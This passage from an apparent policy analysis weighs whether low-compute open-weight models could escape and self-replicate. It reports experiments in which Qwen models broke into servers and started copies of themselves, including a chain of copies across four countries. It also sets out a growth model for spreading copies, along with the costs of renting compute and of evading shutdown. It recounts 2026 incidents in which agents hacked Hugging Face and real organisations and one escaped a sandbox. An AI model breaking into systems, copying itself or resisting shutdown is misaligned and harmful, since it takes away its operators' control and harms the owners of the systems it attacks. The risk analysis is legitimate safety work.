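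If a real escape had four stages and a model completed each 60% of the time, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts, even with every stage as easy as in the tests. RepliBench scores each stage separately, so a model with a high average can still usually fail at one stage, which would end most escape attempts. The institute had also seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by the end of 2025, although models' ability to replicate had improved greatly.

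### Breaking in before copying

The best evidence on low-compute models in 2026 comes from Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Unlike the Fudan team, they required a model to break into another server before installing a working copy of itself there. Each server had one deliberate weakness that was easy to exploit.

They tested four of Alibaba's open-weight models. The largest by active parameters, Qwen3.6-27B, would have needed about 62 trillion pre-training tokens to reach the European threshold, more than three times what Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-72B. All four are therefore very probably below it. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

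| Model | Active parameters | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | not disclosed | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not disclosed | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Success rose with active parameters among the open models, so training compute may well have helped. Better methods helped too. Of the two models of the same size with 3 billion active parameters, the newer gained full control of the server in 81% of runs and the older in 36%.

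The smaller models have also caught up with older frontier models. In the same test, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and GPT-5, released that August, in none. In 2026, Qwen3.6-27B did better than both while running on a single data-centre chip. Opus 4.6 was still far ahead. But the Claude and GPT models used a different scaffold, and they installed copies of an Alibaba model because they could not access their own parameters. Opus 4.6 therefore demonstrated the skills needed for the task but did not copy itself.

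Air and colleagues also ran a chain of break-ins that began with one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy reached a server in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

Qwen3.6-27B followed instructions throughout, so the experiment measured capability and not propensity. It also left out much of the difficulty of a real escape. The model knew which server to attack, the weakness led directly to a password for the whole machine, every target had a suitable chip, and there was no monitoring. On the other hand, the researchers did not fine-tune the models for the task. Many runs failed after the break-in because the model ran out of working memory or a file transfer took too long, and better scaffolds could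 probably fix some of those failures.

### How far the copies could spread

A group of self-copying models grows only if each copy produces more than one successor before somebody shuts it down. The average number of successors is

servers tried × share that are suitable × success rate on suitable servers

A suitable server is one the model can reach and break into, with enough computing power and storage to run a copy. Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time that companies take to detect an intrusion. Suppose a copy tries 20 servers a day for those ten days and succeeds on a third of the suitable ones. If one server in 1,000 is suitable, each copy makes an average of 0.07 new copies, and they soon die out. The number of copies would grow only if more than 1.5% of servers were suitable. For a model that succeeded 81% of the time, that threshold would be about 0.6%.

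Few servers on the public internet have powerful enough chips, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. This obstacle is smaller for models that need less memory. Qwen3.6-27B can run on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas DeepSeek V4-Pro needs at least ten such chips even when compressed. A small model could therefore use many more machines than a large one, although it would be less able to break into them. A model trained with little compute but many parameters would not have this advantage.

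A rogue model could also rent the computers it runs on. At the rates that Air and colleagues quote, a chip to run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, so a thousand would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. The model would need a steady income or a supply of stolen accounts, and large bills attract attention. Running several agents on one chip lowers the cost per agent but slows each of them down.

People could respond by cutting off servers and rented accounts. This is harder if the model copies itself, since each copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes to produce and any copy left running can make more. Even so, a thousand copies of a model that can break into only poorly defended servers would be closer to a bad computer worm than to a catastrophe. Whether they could do more would depend on the model's skills, and frontier models are more skilled.

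A closed model has to get its parameters out of its developer's systems before it can run elsewhere, but an open-weight model's files are already public. In some runs, the models downloaded the files from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from several frontier developers took unauthorised actions. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation scored them. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Meta and Google also had incidents during tests. Air and colleagues mention an earlier case in which Claude Mythos got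 out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, but didn't try to copy itself.

These incidents are stronger evidence of propensity than experiments in which researchers told a model to escape. The OpenAI agents had a legitimate task and pursued it in ways nobody had authorised. But they do not seem to have been trying to gain independence from their operators, and a hacking evaluation gives a model the tools and a reason to attack something. Where tests were misconfigured, the people who set them up are also partly to blame.

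All of these models came from frontier developers, but this is only weak evidence that the behavior is limited to models trained with enormous amounts of compute, because frontier developers also run the most agents. Suppose they account for 90% of the hours that agents work unsupervised, and every agent is equally likely to cause an incident in a given hour. The chance that four independent incidents would all come from frontier developers is then 0.9^4, or about 66%.

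Capability also affects which incidents come to light. An agent that tries to break into a company and fails at once may go unnoticed. Open-weight models do worse than the leading closed models at carrying out complete attacks, so they would succeed less often even if they were equally inclined to try. The incidents therefore support the view that frontier models are more dangerous at present, but they don't show whether those models are more inclined to disobey.

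Disclosure is also uneven. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, even though it had records of their actions. Someone running an open-weight agent on a rented server may keep no such records and has less reason to publish them. The laws in Europe, California and New York will not correct this, because they require incident reports mainly from developers of models above the compute thresholds.
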